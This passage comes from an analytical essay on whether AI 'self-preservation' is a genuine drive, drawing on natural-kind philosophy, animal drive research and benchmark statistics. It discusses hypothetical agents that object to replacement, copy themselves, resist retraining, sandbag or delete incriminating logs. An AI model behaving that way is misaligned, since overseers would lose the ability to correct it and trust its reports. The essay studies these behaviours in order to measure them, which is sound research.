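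A looser notion of cause doesn't avoid these problems. Muhammad Ali Khalidi treats kinds as highly connected points in a network of causes and effects, and doesn't require a mechanism in the strict sense of organised, interacting parts. Onishi and Serpico object that people can draw the same network in more than one way. Suppose a model's attachment to its task leads it to copy itself if it has a spare disk or a cloud account. A researcher could draw one point for attachment plus either form of storage, or two points, one for attachment plus a disk and one for attachment plus a cloud account. Both diagrams describe the same facts, but they could give different numbers of kinds.

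Onishi and Serpico conclude that any satisfactory account of natural kinds will include human interests, although the world determines which categories serve a given purpose, as Boyd also held. Developers who want to remove a drive, for example, can count two mechanisms as distinct when they can change either one without changing the other. They use this criterion because of their purpose, but they need an experiment to find out how many mechanisms there are by that criterion.

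### Must every member share the same mechanism?

Craver also discusses a reading of Boyd on which scientists should split a cluster if more than one mechanism explains it, and lump two supposed kinds together if one mechanism explains both. De Canson defends a similar view of diseases, on which two diseases are distinct because distinct mechanisms underlie them. If applied strictly, the splitting rule would prevent any cluster with several mechanisms from counting as a single kind. If researchers found two mechanisms behind self-preservation, for example, they would have to replace it with two narrower drives.

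Boyd's own statement gives the rule little support. He allowed a definition to include "some or all of the mechanisms", and for species he listed several that operate together. The rule would also exclude many functional kinds, which group things by the job they do, because things that do the same job can work in quite different ways.

The rule doesn't distinguish between kinds whose members all share several mechanisms and kinds whose members depend on different ones. Interbreeding and shared development both act on every mallard, so splitting mallards by mechanism would produce two kinds with exactly the same birds in them. When different members depend on different mechanisms, splitting may make sense, as it does for jade.

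If both stories and reinforcement learning shaped every model that shows the four behaviours, there would be no reason to split AI drives into separate kinds. If one model got the behaviours from stories and another got them from reinforcement learning, splitting would be more reasonable, but it would still depend on what we wanted to infer. Objecting to shutdown might be equally good evidence of self-copying in both models, so an auditor could use a single category. Removing the stories might end the behaviours in only one of the models, so developers who wanted a remedy would need two categories. It therefore seems better to ask which findings about one model also hold for the other than to require the same mechanisms in both from the start.

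Those who require uniform mechanisms must say when two mechanisms are the same. Craver thinks this leads to a regress, which Slater illustrates with liver cells. The cells in his liver and in his wife's are of one kind although they contain separate mechanisms, so they must share a *type* of mechanism. But if sharing a type means that a further mechanism of a single type explains both, we then have to say what makes that further mechanism a single type. Researchers could say that two models share a mechanism if the same intervention has the same effects in both. That would be enough for planning experiments, though it leaves open what makes two interventions the same.

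### Kinds without clusters and clusters that are not kinds

Magnus argues that being a homeostatic property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. Electrons show that it isn't necessary. They are clearly a natural kind, but in current physics their identical mass is a basic feature of the universe that no underlying process maintains.

Magnus argues that a shared cause isn't sufficient to make a cluster of properties a natural kind. The argument takes up the philosopher Dominic Murphy's worry about chartered accountants, who share properties because they all passed the relevant exams. Someone generous might accept accountants as a natural kind, but causes hold together many more trivial clusters. For instance, one company's chatbots might share a greeting, a date format and frequent use of bullet points because the same style guide shaped their fine-tuning,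 but no science needs a name for that cluster.

Magnus concludes that philosophers have merged two questions. The taxonomy question is what distinguishes natural kinds from arbitrary categories, and he answers that successful science in some field can't do without natural kinds. The ontology question is what in the world holds a particular kind together, and for many kinds the answer is a homeostatic property cluster. He thinks Boyd's own account already separates the two questions, so the objection applies only to the popular slogan that natural kinds simply *are* such clusters. For a drive such as self-preservation, researchers therefore have to find the mechanisms and also show that the category improves their predictions or explanations.

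Magnus also distinguishes clusters by their history. All mallards have a common origin, whereas water can form independently on different planets through the same type of cause. If AI models share a drive only because they learned from the same documents, the drive is more like mallards, and a model trained on entirely different material might lack it. If training on long tasks produces the drive regardless of what the documents contain, the drive is more like water, and a researcher could expect it even in a model unrelated to the others.

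Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) raise a more basic objection in *Scientific kinds*, which is that successful sciences use many kinds that Boyd's theory does not cover. The most widely accepted way of classifying microbes into species relies on a genetic marker, as many observable traits as possible, and a DNA comparison in which 70 per cent similarity is the usual threshold. Microbiologists chose that figure because genetic and observable similarities tend to coincide there, and their definition does not mention causes. Another example is functional kinds such as genes, which biologists identify partly by what they contribute to a cell's products. Quite different stretches of DNA can make the same contribution.

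Ereshefsky and Reydon also reject using conditional properties to cover regular differences within a kind. Borrowing an example from Magnus, they point out that no biological mechanism in a female duck supports the property "if male, it has a green head", and that one could attribute the same property to the Eiffel Tower. This objection has less force against AI drives, because a researcher can test a conditional property by deleting an agent's backup copy and seeing whether the agent starts objecting to replacement.

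Ereshefsky and Reydon judge each classification scheme by its aims rather than by a single definition. Its sorting rules must serve those aims, at least some of its principles must be empirically testable, and it must do better than its rivals at producing successful classifications. The last requirement excludes phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. The idea was testable, but phlogiston turned out not to exist.

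"Self-preservation" could pass these tests without being a cluster. A security team might sort incidents by whether the agent's action tended to keep it running, whatever caused the action. The category would be worth keeping if it helped the team find dangerous conduct better than, say, sorting incidents by which permission the agent exceeded. But it would not justify inferring from an agent's objections that the agent also hides its mistakes. Ereshefsky and Reydon consider it dogmatic to limit natural kinds to categories that support such inferences. Their complaint is fair against a theory of all scientific kinds, but the dispute over AI drives is largely about whether one behaviour is evidence of another, so the limit is reasonable here.

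### Kinds as paths of development

All the versions so far compare the properties things have at a given time. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, propose that some kinds consist of things that follow the same path of development. "Homeorhetic" comes from the Greek for "similar flow". Such a path begins where development can go in different directions, and things that have started along it tend to stay on it.

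One of their examples is a theory of agrarian states by Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin. As a state's population grows, it produces more than it needs to subsist, and the surplus pays for roads and irrigation but also for a larger government and elite. Eventually the surplus shrinks. Some states then collapse, others go through long internal conflicts, and others conquer new territory and grow again for a time. Two states could look alike just before this point and still be heading for different outcomes. Historians who compared only the size and growth of states in one year would see a continuous range with no natural divisions. The Goldstone-Turchin theory is one account of how states develop, so the example illustrates the proposal more than it proves it.

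Language models also develop during training, and developers can save copies of a model at intervals. Imagine two models that show the four behaviours equally often halfway through training. In one, the behaviours later fade, while in the other they persist even when the developers alter the training slightly. A test at the halfway point would put both models in the same category, but Serpico and Guala's account would separate them. Boyd's condition 11 allows a kind to change over time, but it does not cover the possibility that things with the same present properties belong to different kinds.

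Serpico and Guala intend their account to include traditional cluster theories, and they accept that human interests still determine which breaks between paths are worth naming. For AI drives, the account also requires evidence from several stages of training. A researcher with only the finished model could study whether its behaviours occur together, but not whether it had entered a distinct path.

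### What each version requires of a drive

| Version | What researchers must show | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's general account | The behaviours occur together, they support one another or at least one mechanism maintains them, and the category helps with prediction or explanation | The behaviours vary independently, or they coincide only by chance |
| Single mechanism | One specific internal state produces all the behaviours | Suppressing that state leaves most of the behaviours unchanged |
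| Several-mechanism cluster | At least two mechanisms, in training or in the trained model, each connect two or more behaviours, and much of the cluster survives the loss of any one | The cluster disappears when one mechanism does, or each behaviour has its own separate cause |
| Stable cluster (Slater) | Some of the behaviours reliably indicate the rest, and would still do so under the changes that matter to the inquiry | The connection disappears under those changes |
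| Classification by aim (Ereshefsky and Reydon) | Sorting actions by whether they keep the system running serves a stated aim better than rival schemes do | Observers can't apply the scheme consistently, or a rival scheme serves the aim better |
| Shared path of development (Serpico and Guala) | Models enter a distinct path during training and stay on it despite small disturbances | Models move freely between the supposed paths |

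## Earlier disputes of the same form: animal drives, emotions and diseases

Psychologists once explained much of animal behaviour by drives, and they had to ask whether a drive such as thirst was a single variable or a convenient name for several things. Experiments did much to change opinion about thirst. Philosophers later argued over whether emotions form one kind, and that dispute went on even where both sides accepted the same facts. They also argued over what sort of thing a psychiatric disorder is.

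### Thirst as a single variable

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a general drive strengthens whatever habits are active in an animal, while stimuli specific to each bodily need favour the responses that satisfy it. Neal Miller, who supported this division, began by showing that fear can be a learned drive in animals. He then turned to hunger and thirst, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Neal Elgar Miller*.

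A single thirst variable is attractive because it reduces the number of relationships to work out. Miller illustrated this in a 1959 essay with three ways of making a rat thirsty and three ways of measuring the result. An experimenter can withhold water, feed the rat dry food or give it a concentrated salt solution. She can then record how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, and how much bitter quinine must be added to the water to stop it drinking. Without a thirst variable, she has to work out how each treatment affects each measure, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 relationships. If every treatment changes thirst, and thirst alone determines every measure, there are only 3 + 3 = 6. With ten treatments and ten measures, the number would fall from 100 to 20.

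If the same assumption holds, and each measure goes up whenever the level of thirst, *T*, does, then two treatments that make a rat drink the same amount must have produced the same *T*. The rat should therefore also press the bar at the same rate and put up with the same amount of quinine after either treatment. If one treatment makes the rat drink more than the other does, it should also make the rat press more, never less.

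Miller and his colleagues compared such measures in the 1950s, and sometimes the measures agreed. In an experiment published in 1957, they let some thirsty rats drink water normally and put water into others through a fistula, a surgical opening into the stomach. They then recorded how much more water the rats drank and how often the rats pressed a bar to get it. By both measures, water taken by mouth reduced thirst more than water put into the stomach.

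Measures of thirst agreed less well in work that Miller reported in 1956. Experimenters put concentrated salt solution into rats' stomachs and recorded drinking, bar-pressing and tolerance of quinine at intervals afterwards. The three measures did not rise and fall together, so thirst seemed to follow a different course depending on the measure used.

Different measures of hunger have given opposite results. *Learning, Motivation, and Their Physiological Mechanisms*, a collection of Miller's papers, includes a study of rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. These rats ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, so they would have seemed hungrier if intake had been the only measure. But they did less work to get food, and quinine put them off it more easily.

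In *Unitary Drives* (1959), the ethologist Robert Hinde drew on disagreements like these to make a general objection to unitary drives, single variables that supposedly control all the behaviour serving one function, such as drinking or nest-building. Hinde accepted that the idea could be a useful shorthand early in an investigation. But it is meant to explain why different measures change together, so it can't help when they change separately. He also thought it encouraged people to look for one mechanism in the nervous system, when several factors might be affecting the behaviour at different points.

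Hinde accepted grouping behaviour by its effects, provided researchers checked the grouping against causes. In 1974 he defined aggression as behaviour aimed at physically injuring another individual, which is a definition by effect. He left out warfare and the killing of prey because their causes are probably quite different.

A defender of the single variable can reply that each measure is also affected by factors of its own. A full stomach may stop a rat from drinking while it still wants water, and a tired rat presses more slowly. The experimental procedure can also make a measure less precise. In one experiment in *Water regulation in the rat*, researchers put water or salt solution into the stomachs of 52 rats and recorded how readily they set off down a runway. The treatment had an effect, but the trials were too close together to show its size precisely. Such replies are reasonable,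 but they make the single-variable account less simple, and its simplicity was what made it attractive. In Miller's example, adding one influence to each of the three measures brings the number of relationships back up to nine.

Drive theory also held that rewards work by reducing a drive, so food delivered straight to the stomach should be a good reward. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, rats in some studies would not press a bar for it. They learned to press when a taste of saccharin came with it, although the taste alone was not enough. In studies where rats did work for food in the stomach, they earned only about 30 per cent of the calories they normally ate. Dogs that received a day's calories through a vein kept eating.

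Physiologists found that thirst has at least two bodily triggers, a rise in the concentration of the blood and a fall in its volume. Almli injected rats with strong salt solution, drew blood from them, or did both, and measured how much they drank over the next six hours. For at least part of that time, the amount they drank after both treatments equaled the sum of the amounts they drank after each treatment alone. A single thirst variable could still explain this, because both changes might add to it.

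Some later work supports a variable of that sort. Minamimoto, Yamada and colleagues (2012), in *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation to obtain water*, argue that monkeys' motivation to get water depends partly on how hydrated they are. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, recorded thirst-promoting neurons while animals drank water that their bodies did not absorb. The neurons became less active in proportion to the amount drunk and stayed that way for tens of minutes. The effect faded after repeated drinking of such water, which indicates that the animals had learned to treat water passing through the mouth as a sign that rehydration would follow. This may partly explain why water by mouth worked better than water in the stomach in Miller's experiment.

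On this evidence, "thirst" is more than a label, because several causes affect the same neurons. But those neurons can't explain all drinking. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, a review of the field, notes that small animals also drink when they eat and in anticipation of thirst, and that in people a pleasant flavour can override the body's regulation of its fluids.

A researcher who suspects that an AI system has a drive should likewise measure it in several ways after several changes, and look for any that make one behaviour more common and another less common. She also needs to know what else affects each measure before she takes a disagreement between measures as evidence against a single cause.

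### Whether emotions and concepts are kinds

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in a 1997 book that emotions are not a natural kind. A sudden fright is brief and automatic, whereas envy can last for years and depends on complicated beliefs about other people, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. He concluded that psychologists should stop using the word "emotion".

Edouard Machery, another philosopher, came to the same conclusion about what psychologists call concepts, the mental representations people use to sort and think about things. He distinguished three types. A prototype of a dog is a summary of what dogs are typically like, an exemplar is a memory of a particular dog, and a theory is a body of beliefs about why dogs are as they are. Machery thinks that each type is a natural kind, but that the three have too little in common for concepts as a whole to be one.

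Both philosophers relied on Boyd's account of kinds, as did some of their critics. Taylor (2018) follows the exchanges in detail in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*. Dan Weiskopf argued that concepts are a kind because every concept can combine with others, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon", and because people store all their concepts in long-term memory. Machery agreed with both points, but answered that prototypes, exemplars and theories probably do different jobs when concepts combine, and that different rules probably govern how people store and retrieve them.

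The dispute about emotions was similar. Louis Charland held that all emotions are felt states that evaluate something, and that this similarity is enough to make them a kind. Griffiths replied that the category of felt states is very broad, so it is natural to look for distinct processes within it. More facts of the kind already cited would not have settled either dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how much similarity a kind requires.

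Taylor traces the impasse to three matters that Boyd's theory leaves open:

- how many properties the members must share, since "a large number" is vague;
- how finely to describe those properties, since "stored in long-term memory" is true of all concepts but "stored according to the same rules" may not be;
- how finely to distinguish one mechanism from another, which is a version of Craver's problem.

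A strict reader and a lenient one can therefore apply the same theory to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. If so, the theory can't by itself justify dropping "emotion" or "concept" from psychology. Taylor still thinks the theory is a good general description of natural kinds, and objects only to using it as a "cookie cutter" to separate kinds from non-kinds.

Taylor thinks it is better to decide whether emotions form a kind by asking whether the properties that all emotions share help psychologists to predict and explain anything. The theory gives no definite answer, but Taylor rejects the inference that emotions must therefore be a borderline case, because that would again mean relying on the theory to decide the question.

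Research on lambs is the main example. If emotions are appraisals of a situation, accompanied by feeling, many mammals should evaluate what happens to them and react. This general prediction was a background assumption that motivated the lamb experiments, but the researchers tested narrower ones. If an animal has a mechanism that registers suddenness, a sudden stimulus should make it startle and speed up its heart. If it has another that registers novelty, it should look towards an unfamiliar stimulus while its heart rate varies. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

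Taylor concludes that emotions are neither clearly a natural kind nor clearly not one, and says the same of concepts. The shared properties are somewhat useful in research, but less so than the finer distinctions. This verdict rests on two case studies. The method also doesn't remove the vagueness, because "successful prediction" is vague too. Its advantage is that new experiments can change the answer. If the broad category of emotion yielded tested predictions that the narrower categories didn't, the case for keeping it would be stronger.

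Researchers who study AI drives should decide, before seeing the results, how much the behaviours must have in common. They should then check whether "self-preservation" predicts anything that a narrower category, such as "objects to shutdown", does not.

### One disease process or several

*What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, the psychologist Peter Zachar and Craver, compares four answers to its title question. A disorder might have an essence, roughly as a disease caused by a single faulty gene does. It might be a product of the culture in which doctors diagnose it. It might be a practical grouping, kept for as long as it is useful. Or it might be what they call a mechanistic property cluster, a concept adapted from Boyd's account of species.

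They rejected essences because psychiatric disorders have many causes and unclear boundaries. They thought the cultural answer ignores the physiological mechanisms by which doctors could recognise the same disorder in different societies. The practical answer doesn't require patients with the same diagnosis to share any causes, which is a drawback if psychiatrists want to connect diagnoses with causes. That left the cluster view, in which mechanisms at several levels, from the biological to the psychological, interact and reinforce one another to produce a disorder's typical features. On this view, some patients are central examples of a disorder and others are marginal.

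In depression, for example, someone who sleeps badly may be too tired to see friends, feel guilty about neglecting them, and then sleep worse. Another person may enter the same cycle through guilt after a bereavement. The symptoms would occur together in both people even though they started with different ones, and each symptom would help cause the others.

de Canson gives a single process a larger role. The argument is conditional: if diseases are natural kinds, then the disease process is the mechanism that makes them homeostatic property clusters. By the disease process de Canson means what goes on in the body throughout the illness, as opposed to what first brought it on. Smoking can lead to lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another. They have two diseases, because in the first person lung cells divide uncontrollably and in the second too little blood flows through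 the arteries of the heart.

Multiple sclerosis is de Canson's main example. Immune cells called T cells bind to myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and damage it. They also recruit other immune cells, which do further damage, until the affected nerves carry signals poorly. When this happens in the optic nerve, the patient loses vision. The damaged areas appear as lesions on scans of the brain and spinal cord. Because immune activity drives the disease, many patients respond well to drugs that suppress that activity.

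This is much better evidence for a common cause than the symptoms merely occurring together, because each link explains a different feature of the illness. It is still incomplete, because nobody yet understands how the disease process produces fatigue, the most debilitating symptom for many patients.

De Canson does not count "fever of unknown origin" as a disease, because doctors use the term for patients who share a symptom and perhaps nothing else. De Canson also excludes slightly low iron, because it often causes no symptoms, so there is no cluster for it to explain. In iron deficiency anaemia, by contrast, the shortage of iron reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, which causes breathlessness, dizziness and tiredness.

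To support the general claim, de Canson points out that when medical researchers find a group of symptoms that occur together, they look for the mechanism behind it. That is a fair description, but an assumption that guides a search can be false in a particular case. Depression may be such a case, since it overlaps considerably with anxiety, and de Canson allows that the two may not be separate natural kinds. The real psychiatric diseases would then differ from the present diagnoses. Kendler and his co-authors could still count depression as a kind with blurred edges if its mechanisms reinforce one another.

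Part of this disagreement comes from Craver's problem of how abstractly to describe a mechanism. In one form of multiple sclerosis, certain immune cells repair some of the damaged myelin and symptoms partly recede between attacks, while in another form neither happens. De Canson accepts that doctors can count these as one disease or two, whichever suits the occasion. By the same reasoning, someone could describe the whole cycle of poor sleep, tiredness and guilt as one mechanism.

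But a practical difference would remain. If a single process produces all the symptoms, stopping it early should prevent all of them. If the symptoms instead sustain one another, treating a patient's insomnia might weaken the cycle without ending it, because guilt and tiredness could still reinforce each other.

Anyone who proposes a mechanism for an AI drive should therefore show how it leads to each of the behaviours, and count any behaviour they can't connect to it as unexplained. They should also test whether the behaviours promote one another.

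## Choosing what to measure and testing whether the behaviours occur together

Boyd's first condition for a kind is that its properties occur together in an important number of cases. Each mallard is obviously one case, but researchers studying AI drives first have to decide what counts as a case. They also have to choose behaviours that could occur without each other, or a finding that they occur together will simply follow from how the behaviours were defined.

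### What has the drive

Suppose the server agent objects to its replacement in one conversation and later deletes an incriminating log entry in a separate conversation. The same thing has shown both behaviours if the drive belongs to the model's weights, but not if it belongs to the model as it runs in a single conversation.

Philosophers who ask whether language models have minds face the same choice. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for what might have a mind. A drive in the sense used here doesn't require a mind, but it could belong to any of these candidates.

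The weights are the simplest candidate for what to measure, since they are what a developer trains and releases. Beckmann and Butlin credit David Chalmers with the objection that a model behaves too differently across contexts for one coherent description to fit all its behaviour. A model might resist shutdown when it plays the villain of a story and accept it when it plays an office assistant. Its weights would then have only a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain contexts.

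Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger candidate is a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. They point out that a model reuses intermediate results from earlier text when it processes later text. In one experiment they describe, a model completing a rhyming couplet represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with it. An email about Friday's replacement could likewise put the agent into a state that affects the rest of that conversation but is absent from other conversations with the same weights.

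A drive could also belong to a character that the model plays. Lu and colleagues also had three models play 275 characters and recorded the average activations for each. The activations differed mainly in how far the character was from the model's usual assistant, with teachers and librarians near it and ghosts and demons far away. Other researchers found an activation pattern that indicates which tasks a model favours. It was strong for creative writing when the model played its usual assistant, and for writing phishing emails when it played an evil character. A preference for staying in operation might also depend on the character.

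*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters are not intrinsic to a single model, because several models can help to produce the same character in one conversation.

The remaining candidate is a family of models, such as all the versions a company sells under one name. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes that a system can remain the same through retraining if it keeps the same technical function, is judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness and meets them to a compatible degree. This suits regulators, who must decide when a retrained product needs a new approval. It suits research on drives less well, because a version that began to resist shutdown might no longer count as the same system. Researchers studying whether a drive persists through a family should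 instead define the family by, for example, descent from the same pretrained network.

| What has the drive | One case | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One trained model | How often different models show each behaviour |
| A running instance | One conversation | Different conversations with the same model |
| A character | One character, in any model that plays it | Different characters |
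| A model family | One line of related models | Different families |

What to measure depends on the purpose. A company deciding which model to release needs to compare weights, whereas an operator who has just seen an agent object to shutdown needs to know what the agent will do in the rest of that conversation. Either way, one episode isn't enough to establish a drive. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that approved outputs don't establish a durable disposition, which must remain stable when conditions and incentives change. Zare also requires a lasting history and an integrated model of the self for character in the ethical sense, but a drive only has to recur.

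### Why comparing models is not enough

Researchers usually use a correlation coefficient, *r*, to measure how closely two behaviours go together. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relationship between them, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

Two behaviours can be perfectly correlated across models but unrelated within a single model. Suppose three models object to shutdown in 20, 40 and 60 per cent of test situations, and each hides its mistakes as often as it objects. The correlation across the models is 1. Now suppose the middle model faces 100 situations in which it could do either or both, and it objects in 40 and hides a mistake in 40. If the behaviours are unrelated within this model, it will do both in about 16 situations (40 per cent of 40). It then hides a mistake in about 40 per cent of situations whether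 it objects (16 of 40) or not (24 of 60), so an operator who sees it object learns nothing about whether it is also hiding a mistake.

The middle model might argue only when it predicts it can win and conceal things only when it predicts it can't, so it would never do both at once. The two behaviours would then be negatively correlated within that model, but the correlation across the three models would still be 1.

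The opposite can also happen. Suppose an instruction to finish the job at all costs makes every model more likely both to object and to hide mistakes. The two behaviours will then correlate across prompts in each model. But if all the models react equally to the instruction, their overall rates will be the same, and comparing the models will show no correlation.

Correlations across models and within a single model both matter, because they test different accounts. The several-mechanism account is partly a claim about which behaviours occur together across models, so comparing models tests it directly. On the common-cause account, a state inside a model produces the behaviours. If that state is stronger in some situations than in others, the behaviours should become more and less common together within that model.

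To test a single model, a researcher could write 50 sets of instructions that differ in how strongly they stress the job and what character they assign. She runs a separate test for each of the four behaviours 20 times under each set, for a total of 4,000 runs. She then checks whether the instructions that make objecting more common also make copying, resisting and hiding more common. Because the tests are separate, an agent that has copied itself in one test still has its usual reasons to object in another.

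### Behaviours that are not restatements of one another

Scores for "resists shutdown" and "tries to stay switched on" would correlate in any set of models, because both phrases describe the same act. A test of a drive therefore needs to measure behaviours that a model could show separately.

The four in the server example meet this requirement, because none of them implies any of the others.

The behaviours could still occur together for a reason other than self-preservation. Giving false answers during retraining and deleting a log entry are both deceptive, so a model with a general habit of deception might do both without tending to preserve itself. Researchers therefore need comparison behaviours, such as lying to a customer about a delivery date. If hiding mistakes correlates as strongly with that lie as with self-copying, deception explains the link at least as well as self-preservation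 does.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend such controls for all research that describes AI failures in human terms. For instance, a tool meant to detect deceptive intent should not flag a model that is sarcastic or honestly mistaken. They also warn that researchers often use one word for different things. Two benchmarks are meant to measure situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but one consists entirely of tasks on a Linux computer and the other mostly of questions and answers. If two studies of "self-preservation" differed that much, their results could disagree only because the tests were different.

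### How judges and thresholds change the rates

Once researchers have chosen the behaviours, they need a way to decide whether each response shows them. They usually use another language model, called a judge, to score each response. They then pick a threshold, for example by counting every response that scores below 30 out of 100 as misaligned.

Gupta and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by re-scoring the same responses from studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. The proportion that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which judge was used and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

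Including or excluding the cutoff score itself can change the measured rate, because judges may favour round numbers. If 4 responses in 100 score below 30 and another 6 score exactly 30, the rate is 4 per cent under the rule "below 30" and 10 per cent under "30 or below".

Agreement between judges and people is reassuring only if both have the information they need to decide. Gupta and colleagues found that the ground truth was missing from 18 per cent of the scenario prompts in a deception benchmark whose developers had reported 97.1 per cent agreement with humans.

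Scoring errors also change correlations. Random errors weaken them. If two behaviours truly correlate at 0.6, and 70 per cent of the variation in each set of scores is real, the scores will correlate at only 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.42. Errors shared across behaviours can strengthen correlations. A judge biased against blunt writing will give a blunt model lower marks on every behaviour, which will make the behaviours seem correlated. Checking records of whether a file moved or a log entry disappeared avoids this problem, so researchers should prefer such records to a judge's scores wherever they exist.

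### A general dimension of good conduct in 24 models

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) made the broadest comparison of models so far. They tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which a simulated user applies increasing pressure. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking and self-preservation. A judge model scored each response from 1 (the exact failure being tested for) to 5 (exemplary conduct).

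To find out whether the behaviours occur together, they used principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis. The first component is a weighted sum of the behaviour scores, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible between models. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the component. Once standardised, each of the 37 behaviours contributes one unit of variance. The first component accounted for 22.28 of the 37 units, or 60.2 per cent, and the next for 7.8 per cent. In random data of the same size, the first component would exceed 5.34 units about one time in twenty.

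Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3 per cent were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. Models that resisted manipulation, for example, also tended to avoid deception. Petrova and Burden compare this result to the *g* factor in intelligence research, a general dimension inferred because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

The size of the first component depends partly on which behaviours are listed. The list includes both "privacy" and "privacy protection", both "autonomy" and "appropriate autonomy", and separate entries for deception, strategic deception, deception resistance and deceptive alignment. Scores for deception and strategic deception correlated at 0.932, as expected from their similar definitions. Each near-duplicate adds a unit of variance that the first component can easily account for.

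Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, which indicates how consistently a set of measures ranks the models. But alpha rises with the number of measures, *k*, as well as with their average correlation, *r̄*:

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

With 37 measures and an average correlation of 0.54 between them, alpha is 0.98. It would still be 0.90 if the average correlation were only 0.2, so a high alpha is weak evidence that one thing underlies all the scores.

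The behaviours might occur together simply because more capable models do better at everything. Petrova and Burden checked this for 19 of the models and found a correlation of 0.72 between the general component and a standard index of capability, so capability accounts for about half of the component's variance (0.72² ≈ 0.52). If each behaviour is related to capability only through the general component, and all load on it equally, holding capability constant would reduce the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36. On that assumption, capability explains a good deal of the pattern, but not all of it.

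Shared training might explain much of the rest, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. Suppose one company can afford separate safety exercises for honesty, privacy and shutdown, and another can afford none of them. The first company's model will score better on all three, so the behaviours will correlate across models even though each behaviour has its own cause within each model. A general component across models is therefore compatible with the behavioural-list account.

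### The exception for self-preservation

Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with high general scores are less self-preserving. They suggest that general alignment training won't reduce self-preservation, so it may need targeted treatment. They also suggest that the negative loading may reflect a tension between pursuing goals persistently and accepting shutdown.

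Their scoring guide doesn't fit the first of these claims. In its example, a user asks whether the model would want a kill switch removed. A model that clearly supports keeping the switch scores 5, and one that argues against keeping it scores 1. A high score for self-preservation thus means *less* self-preserving conduct. The negative loading would then mean that models with better general scores are slightly more self-preserving.

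Petrova and Burden's reading would be right if they had reversed the scores for this behaviour, but they don't mention doing so. If they had, self-preservation would not be an exception. Well-behaved models would show less of it, as they show less deception, and the minus sign would only reflect the reversed scoring.

The loading of −0.113 is too close to zero to establish whether the true value is positive or negative. With 24 models, a correlation must be above about 0.40 or below about −0.40 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loading runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. The most negative correlation between self-preservation and any single behaviour, −0.260 with resistance to harmful system prompts, is also too weak to meet this threshold. These calculations assume that the 24 models are independent, but several came from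 the same company and probably had similar training, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The top of the interval, 0.30, is still far below the loadings of most other behaviours, 22 of which are 0.8 or higher. In this sample, a model's general score was therefore a poor guide to its self-preservation score. Self-preservation may be separate from the other behaviours, or these scenarios may have measured it badly. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, had a loading of only 0.232, probably because nearly every model did well, which left little variation to correlate with other scores.

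A bigger limitation for the theory of drives is that the analysis uses a single score for self-preservation, so it can't show whether objecting, copying, resisting and hiding go together. There is some reason to doubt that the label covers one thing. The benchmark has another behaviour, "self-preferential bias", which Petrova and Burden define as avoiding bias toward the model's own continuation. That sounds like the same tendency, but its loading was 0.496. With so few models, the gap between this loading and the one for self-preservation is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. It is therefore a reason to test whether self-preservation is one tendency, but not evidence that it isn't.

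Sorting conduct into good and bad can also hide a drive. "Goal stability", which means keeping to one's objectives under pressure, counts as good conduct in this benchmark and had a loading of 0.894. Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced AI to tend to protect its goals. A researcher looking for that tendency would have to score resistance to a manipulative user and resistance to authorised retraining separately, then check whether the same models showed both.

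### How fine-tuning changes eight behaviours

Researchers can also change a model and see which behaviours change together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, using a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight models with public weights, training a separate copy of each on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code and bad financial advice, for a total of 104 fine-tuned models. They measured eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making up facts), sycophancy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

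For each behaviour they compared the rate before fine-tuning with the rate afterwards, and expressed the change as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 20 per cent of tests before fine-tuning and in 60 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The researchers left out test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, since a model trained on insecure code would naturally write more of it. They also trained control models on acceptable answers, nearly all to the same prompts. The average shift was 0.233 for the models trained on bad data and −0.023 for the controls, so the content of the answers caused the shift.

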